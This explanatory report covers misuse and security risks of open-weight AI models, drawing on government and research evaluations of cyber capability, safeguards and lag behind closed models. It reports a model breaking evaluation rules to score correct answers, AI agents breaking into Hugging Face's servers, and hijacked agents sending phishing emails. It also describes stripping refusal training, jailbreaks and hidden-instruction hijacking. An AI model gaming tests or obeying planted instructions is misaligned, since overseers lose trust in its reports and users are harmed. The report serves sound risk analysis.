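# Misuse and security risks of increasingly capable open-weight AI models

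## What open-weight models are and what control is lost on release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what output it produces from a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through a service the developer runs, such as a chat website or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, while Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is open-weight.

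Most of a developer's safeguards against misuse are built into the service that hosts the model, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy bypasses them. Being able to run a model outside the developer's service is also much of the appeal of open-weight models. A hospital can keep its records in the building, and a linguist can adapt the model to a language that its developer ignored.

### Weights and the cost of running them

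A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To answer a question, a computer runs the text through a very long series of multiplications and additions that use the model's weights, which are fixed numbers. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In training, the developer runs much the same calculation over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads the finished weights can use them without paying that cost or having the training data or training code.

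Running the model still takes hardware that can hold its weights in fast memory. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight, and running it takes a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards. Moonshot built the preceding model, Kimi K3, as a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the weights take part in computing each token. This reduces arithmetic but saves little memory, since the next token may need different weights. Moonshot itself ran short of machines and, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July.

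A 1.8-billion-weight version of Tencent's translation model Hy-MT2 compresses to 440 megabytes, small enough to run on a phone with no internet connection, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were about 400 times the size of others. They warn against treating all open-weight models as one kind of risk.

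### Open weights and open source

People often call all these models "open source", but most developers publish less than that term implies. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data. With the weights alone, a user can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, now also has a definition for AI. In the analysis behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that this definition asks for. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it has no obvious motive to understate how open the releases are.

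Bengio and colleagues order the release options from least to most open. Closed models are those whose developers offer only an app, offer an API, or let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Models with downloadable weights are more open, followed by releases such as BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, which include data and code but restrict some uses. The most open releases make everything public and place no restrictions on use. Licences vary at every level. Moonshot, for example, requires very large operators of K3.1 Pro to reach a separate agreement with it. Missing data and code hinder research but matter much less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

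Chinese companies publish most of the popular open-weight models as of late 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Other Chinese open-weight models include Z.AI (Zhipu)'s GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family. Tencent has announced Hy4 and promised to release its weights. In the United States, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind each have open-weight models, and Amazon has released its first, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). On 3 December, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

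### What a closed developer controls

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer runs or supervises, so the developer can record what people ask and look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could help with biological weapons. The company could find this out partly because Claude runs on a closed system, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An open-weight model running on someone's own machine does not have to send anything back, so its developer cannot see abuse or trace it to a source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and for Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and has a commercial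 stake in the subject.

The developer can also run filters, which are programs, often small models themselves, that check each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. The service can add a hidden watermark to images or text before sending them. Whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to use any of these safeguards. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights. Tse and colleagues think this is worth doing because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users, but they concede that anyone with the weights can trivially switch the filter off.

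A closed developer can also ban a user, as Anthropic did in the cases it found, limit how many requests a customer sends, or ask for proof of identity. The developer loses these controls when people can download a model and run it without an account. That leaves only the licence, which is hard to enforce against someone the developer cannot see. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use even though the licence expressly forbade it.

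Safeguards also need repair, because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should decline. The developer of a closed model can change the filter or retrain the model, then move every user to the new version. If the repair fails, it can take the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can guarantee users will adopt it, and a user who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old file.

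Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all of these controls over downloaded copies. It keeps them on its own hosted version, so Moonshot can still ban someone from its Kimi service, but that person can then download the weights or use another company that hosts them. Downloaded copies do retain refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, but users can remove this safeguard, often with little effort.

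Developers' control over closed models is also incomplete, and a fair comparison has to account for that. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service some developers sell, and that providers see little of what happens downstream. A thief who copied closed weights would escape every control described above, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The choice is therefore between partial control and almost none. How much that difference matters depends on how often partial control catches serious misuse, which outsiders can rarely measure.

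### Why nobody can recall a released model

A set of weights is a file of numbers. Every copy works as well as the original and runs without any key or permission from the developer. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but deletion doesn't affect copies that people already hold or have uploaded elsewhere. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within a month of its release in September 2026. The number of people who kept a copy is surely smaller, since one user may download a model many times, but the model can be redistributed from a single surviving copy.

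A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them once they are published. Waiting therefore keeps both options open, which is especially valuable when nobody is sure what the model can do, but it delays people who would put the weights to good use. A model's capabilities can also grow after release, because later fine-tuning methods and software tools can get more out of the same weights.

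### Who can act on the weights

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit a release into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on ready-made software, published jailbreaks and other bypass tools. Skilled developers have a single server and can use public tools for editing or fine-tuning, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it, which are software systems in which the model uses other programs to carry out long tasks. Well-resourced actors have money, computing power, expertise and private data comparable to a model developer's.

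A closed developer can try to give some of these groups access and keep others out, but publishing the weights lets all of them in, and each group can use what another makes. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user needs no more skill to download it than to download the original. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for a model edited to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face hosts over 3 million public models, according to figures from its autumn report cited in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), so the label appears on well under one per cent of them. That proportion is good evidence of what most people do with open models but a poor measure of the danger, because one good copy of a capable model without its safeguards can serve everybody.

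Hardware is the main constraint on this. The largest models need a server that few individuals own, and Tse and colleagues conclude that for frontier open-weight models, those near the most capable of their day, the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This seems right for people who want to run the model themselves, but someone with the hardware can also host a copy stripped of its safeguards and sell access to customers who need only an internet connection. Such a host could keep records and ban users, and the authorities might find it and shut it down. That could restore a little of the lost control, though not over groups that run the model on their own servers.

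### What openness is good for

Running a model on an organisation's own machines protects privacy because sensitive data is never sent to another company's servers, and the model keeps working where the internet connection is poor. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. According to 凤凰网's account of the Hugging Face report, the list price per million output tokens is $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 did better in a test of designing a web page in one attempt. One web design test does not show that the two models are equally capable, and some of the price difference may be because GLM-5.2 is smaller. But competition also holds the price down, since any company with the hardware can host published weights where the licence allows it.

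Open weights give researchers access that an API does not. Some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, requires the weights. Outside auditors can also check a developer's claims on a copy that nobody will change or withdraw during the audit. Bengio and colleagues caution that having more people examine a model makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw.

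Some of the most concrete benefits of open-weight models come from local adaptation. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Broader economic evidence is thin. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specific to advanced open-weight models and had to infer their likely value from research on open-source software.

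Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms, partly because released weights cannot be recalled. Alibaba announced in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then in November offered the newer Qwen4-Max Preview by subscription only, with no stated plan to release its weights. Anyone who already holds older Qwen weights keeps them. A closed provider's safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified reverse engineering as an attack and blocked parts of the investigation, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies made a similar case for defenders in a letter that July. This independence is limited, however, because a flaw in a popular base model can spread to whatever people build on it, and developers have built over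 170,000 derivatives on Qwen alone.

Many of these benefits do not require the most capable weights. The cassava model fits on a phone, and a clinic that wants summaries of its own notes may not need a model near the frontier. Bengio and colleagues concede that the benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Cases like Hugging Face's are harder because the defender wants a model that is about as capable as the attacker's and free of a provider's restrictions, and attackers want the same kind of model.

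## How soon open models match the closed frontier

Closed models usually reach a new capability before open-weight models do. The lag between the two releases gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar capability and run it without the developer's safeguards.

To measure a lag, testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the closed model that the open one matches, and subtract one release date from the other. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The lag doesn't measure how far closed models have advanced since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, had already scored 60.

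The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), but withheld the weights during two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Using the announcement date instead of the weights' release date makes the lag look two weeks shorter. Testers count from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, but most people couldn't use the model then because Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, as its researchers describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

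### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber study

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis examines GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

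Half of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, attacking a website, breaking cryptography or reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works from its compiled form). Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience. Another 25 call for roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

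GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the most cyber-capable models four months earlier. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level had only eight tasks, which is a small sample. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. UK AISI also ran its full suite of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. This strengthens the comparison, because two models that perform equally well on a small token budget can perform differently on a larger one.

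The other half used cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with vulnerabilities. In the range "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network and has to complete a 32-step attack across four subnets and about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

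UK AISI concluded from these results that recent open models trail the closed cyber frontier by 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek's lag on the simulated network was evidently longer. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That earlier figure comes from internal evaluations, so outsiders will find it harder to check that the gap has narrowed than to check the new results.

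The open models were also much cheaper. A 100-million-token run on the range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. UK AISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs on the range for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts make up for some lack of skill when failure has no consequences, but in a real network each failure risks alerting somebody.

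The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks, because it has few ranges and because, when a run stalls, testers can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The testers also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so UK AISI thinks the study slightly underestimates them.

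In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever observed. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those jumps, and UK AISI warned that this result could not be used to predict whether later open models would match the jumps themselves. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) had reported a guess from Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, who expected open models to reach Mythos's cyber capabilities in a matter of months.

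### Estimates of general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the lag across many subjects at once. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

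The estimated lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the underlying benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, which gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

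In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its general estimate has since risen slightly, while UK AISI's cyber estimate has fallen. I don't think these trends conflict, because the two organisations used different tasks, periods and rules for what counts as a match.

Epoch thinks its figure may understate the gap. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private benchmarks may overstate it, according to the same article, because the people who run them often access open models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look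 weaker than it is.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids the hosting problem by running downloaded weights on its own cloud servers. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the model about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and two of the nine were closed to the public.

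To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from educational testing, with the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on any given task.

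CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a six-month lag. In cyber it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a four-month lag and the same match that UK AISI found. The individual scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
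|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

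The models score so close to the maximum on the science and mathematics tests that these tests can hardly separate them, so similar scores there don't show that the lag has gone. On PortBench, a private test that developers can't tune for, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview. Z.AI had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

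### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026, and the launch results made the lag look very small. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena and ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Opus 4.8 was then 49 days old, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his view that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

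Others doubted K3's benchmark scores. In *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 for benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Clark works for a competitor, but thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also expected the model to be less impressive in practice than its scores suggested, and guessed that it was about six months behind the closed frontier, and at least four.

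Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyberattack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most capable closed models had finished in six and seven.

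The difference was starker on ExploitBench, where a model receives a known flaw in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 per cent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this round. But K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The leading closed models achieved it for an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not see results this strong. Moonshot's hosting setup limited the tests the two institutes could run on K3, and K3's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone.

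GLM-5.3 then built complete exploits, which K3 could not do. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people regard open ones as dangerous, which is a reason to want others to replicate the result. Still, Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) later showed it building attacks on six recent Firefox releases.

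On ExploitBench, an open model matched one of April's jumps about four months later. The lag is longer on Epoch's broader index of cyber capability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on that index. I would use the broader figure for cyber skill in general and keep the ExploitBench result in mind for the specific dangerous skill it tests.

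The scores may also slightly overstate GLM-5.3's abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model succeed at some multistage attacks, but also found it violating instructions in separate evaluations. If a model breaks a test's rules to get a right answer, its score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure.

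Raschka estimates a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, which is shorter than any of these cyber lags. Given what happened with K3, that figure can't be read as a cyber lag until K3.1 Pro has been through a test like the joint one.

### Distillation and cheaper training

A developer that follows the frontier wastes less computing power on dead ends than the one that leads it, because the follower knows that a capability is possible and can read other developers' papers on methods that worked.

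A developer may also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers and any working it shows, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar text. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, and it gives the developer worked solutions that it would otherwise have to pay experts to write or find through long trial and error.

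Companies can legitimately distill their own models, but closed providers commonly forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. The security company Graphistry suggested in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that this, if true, would explain the narrowing gap. Z.AI did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

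The release dates make part of the claim seem doubtful. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, under three weeks after Opus 4.8 (about 28 May) and almost eight weeks after GPT-5.5 (23 April). Z.AI could have collected outputs from Opus 4.8, used them in a late round of fine-tuning and released the result in that time, but this can't account for most of what the model had learned. The timing is more plausible for GPT-5.5.

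Kimi K3's uneven performance has raised suspicion that it was distilled from closed models. thezvi calls it "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* raises distillation as a possible reason for its poor exploit results. This is plausible because closed services block many requests for working exploits, so a developer copying their answers would collect plenty of ordinary programming and few complete attacks. But a developer that spent less effort on hacking skills would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone can't show whether Kimi K3 was distilled.

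GLM-5.3's improvement shows that a follower can also advance without training a new model from scratch. Z.AI says it kept GLM-5.2's base model, which comes from the first and most expensive stage of training, on huge amounts of text. It says every gain came from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. The two models were announced about two months apart. If Z.AI's account is right, people had already downloaded a model that could gain much of the ability to build exploits through better post-training.

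Epoch AI's data suggest that matching an existing frontier model takes much less computation than training the original. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, from the previous August. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. The saving may come from better methods, distillation or both.

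### Chips and long tasks

Developers of open models still need chips to catch up with the closed frontier. Moonshot ran out of capacity days after it unveiled K3, and the next step up may be harder. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* argues that a model in the class of Mythos or GPT-6 Astra probably needs larger groups of tightly connected chips, or a newer generation of memory, because spreading the computation over slower links becomes impractical. This is one reader's judgement, but it fits thezvi's impression that K3 is further behind in the first stage of training than in post-training. If that is right, developers like Z.AI can keep improving an existing base model for a while but will then need a larger one.

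Open models also lag further behind on long tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full 32 steps, so the newest closed models were well ahead of the one GLM-5.2 matched.

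Models that look similar on short tasks can differ widely on long ones because small differences in reliability compound with each step. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at each step 93 per cent of the time will finish about one run in ten, as K3 did. To finish six in ten, it needs to succeed at each step a little over 98 per cent of the time. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others and a model can retry, but the example shows how a gap of about five percentage points on single steps can become a sixfold gap in completed attacks.

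This could also help open models catch up. A modest improvement in reliability would sharply raise K3's completion rate, so an open model's lag on long attacks could shrink faster than its lag on short tasks.

### From months to task length

A lag of six months means more when models are improving quickly. One way to allow for this is to ask how long a task models can handle, using the time that a human expert would need for it. If that length doubles every *T* months and an open model is *L* months behind, then the closed frontier can handle tasks that are

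2^(L/T)

times as long. Take a doubling time of 4.7 months and UK AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months. The ratio is 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, at the short end and 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8, at the long end. When the best closed models can do tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best open ones can do tasks of roughly three and a half to five and a half hours.

In its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI estimated that the length of feasible cyber tasks was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the same calculation for the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months implies that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. Open models are now fewer months behind, but the ratio may be the same or slightly larger. As thezvi says of K3, the months are "denser now". Whatever happens to the ratio, a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare.

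These estimates depend heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows precisely. UK AISI's figure of eight months, which it called an upper bound, would lower today's ratio to between 1.4 and 1.8. For software engineering, scaling01 estimates about four months, which would raise the ratio to between 2 and 3.4.

Part of the uncertainty comes from measurement, because testers have to estimate how long a human would take on each task, and experts disagree. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes a study that used ten offensive security professionals to calibrate the times for 291 tasks. The best models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.2 hours, and GLM-5, an open model from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind. Requiring a higher success rate would give shorter task lengths and might give a different doubling time.

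A single exceptional model can also skew the trend. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, an Epoch AI analysis placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploit development. The older, longer doubling time may still be the better guide if this was a one-off jump, but if later models keep up that pace, even a doubling time of 4.7 months could be too long.

The formula also assumes that a lag measured on short tasks holds for long ones. GLM-5.2's results on the simulated network suggest that it doesn't, so the upper end of the ratio is probably more accurate for long attacks.

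## Why safeguards in released models come off, and which last longer

Refusal training is the main safeguard that stays in a model after people download it. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply. This changes whether the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge intact. It learned subjects such as virology and programming earlier, in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath.

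Anyone who holds the weights can remove refusal training quickly and cheaply, and users can also weaken it by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a review that draws mostly on work up to 2025, cites studies in which fine-tuning for a harmless purpose brought harmful behaviour back. A more durable safeguard has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or confine it to a part the developer can remove before release.

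### How much released models refuse

Some open-weight models refuse so few requests that a user may not need to tamper with their safeguards. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* takes these results from TechCrunch, and this secondhand account leaves it unclear how SaferAI worded the tasks.

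Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a request depends heavily on the wording. CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. On ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no bad purpose, it never refused to work on the attack. SaferAI's finding of zero refusals fits these results if its tasks also stated no bad purpose. Attackers have no reason to state their purpose, so refusals that depend on it stop mostly careless people. A stricter model would also refuse legitimate work, since a security team testing its own browser asks for the same exploit.

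In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the US models, and in more detail. The testers scored how fully the model answered but did not check whether the answers were correct. The US models ran with the filters that their developers place around the hosted service, while GLM-5.2 ran from downloaded weights with only its own training to restrain it. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what users of each model encounter, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from worse refusal training.

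The UK AI Security Institute also found in its July cyber study that safeguards hardly hindered its testers, apart from occasional refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro. Closed services have weaknesses too, but their developers can at least patch them. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

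Older DeepSeek models did worse than GLM-5.2. In September 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published results for three of them in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the US reference models. The announcement came with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates", so its framing deserves some caution, but framing is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Openness alone probably doesn't explain it either, since one of the four US models evaluated was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published.

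NIST also reported on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the US frontier models. In a simulated office, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. By July 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was much more resistant. CAISI tested it with 31 public hijacking attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system wrote new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones, though this test covered only one task.

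Openness does not undermine resistance to hijacking in the same way it undermines refusals, which protect other people from the person running the model. Resistance to hijacking protects the person running the model, who therefore has good reason to keep it.

Somebody who wants a model without refusals can also find one ready-made. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, which is consistent with the more than 8,000 "abliterated" models that CBS News counted on Hugging Face. These totals are rough, since one altered model may appear several times in different sizes and file formats, and they count small, weak models the same as strong ones. Hosting sites struggle to find uploads that break their rules, partly because nobody has a cheap way to test thousands of models.

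### Filtering dangerous text out of the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the text before training, so the model never learns the subject and an attacker has nothing to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and one without.

The filter first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents relevant to weapons. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish the dangerous topics from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, and all the filtering took a day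 and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 cards.

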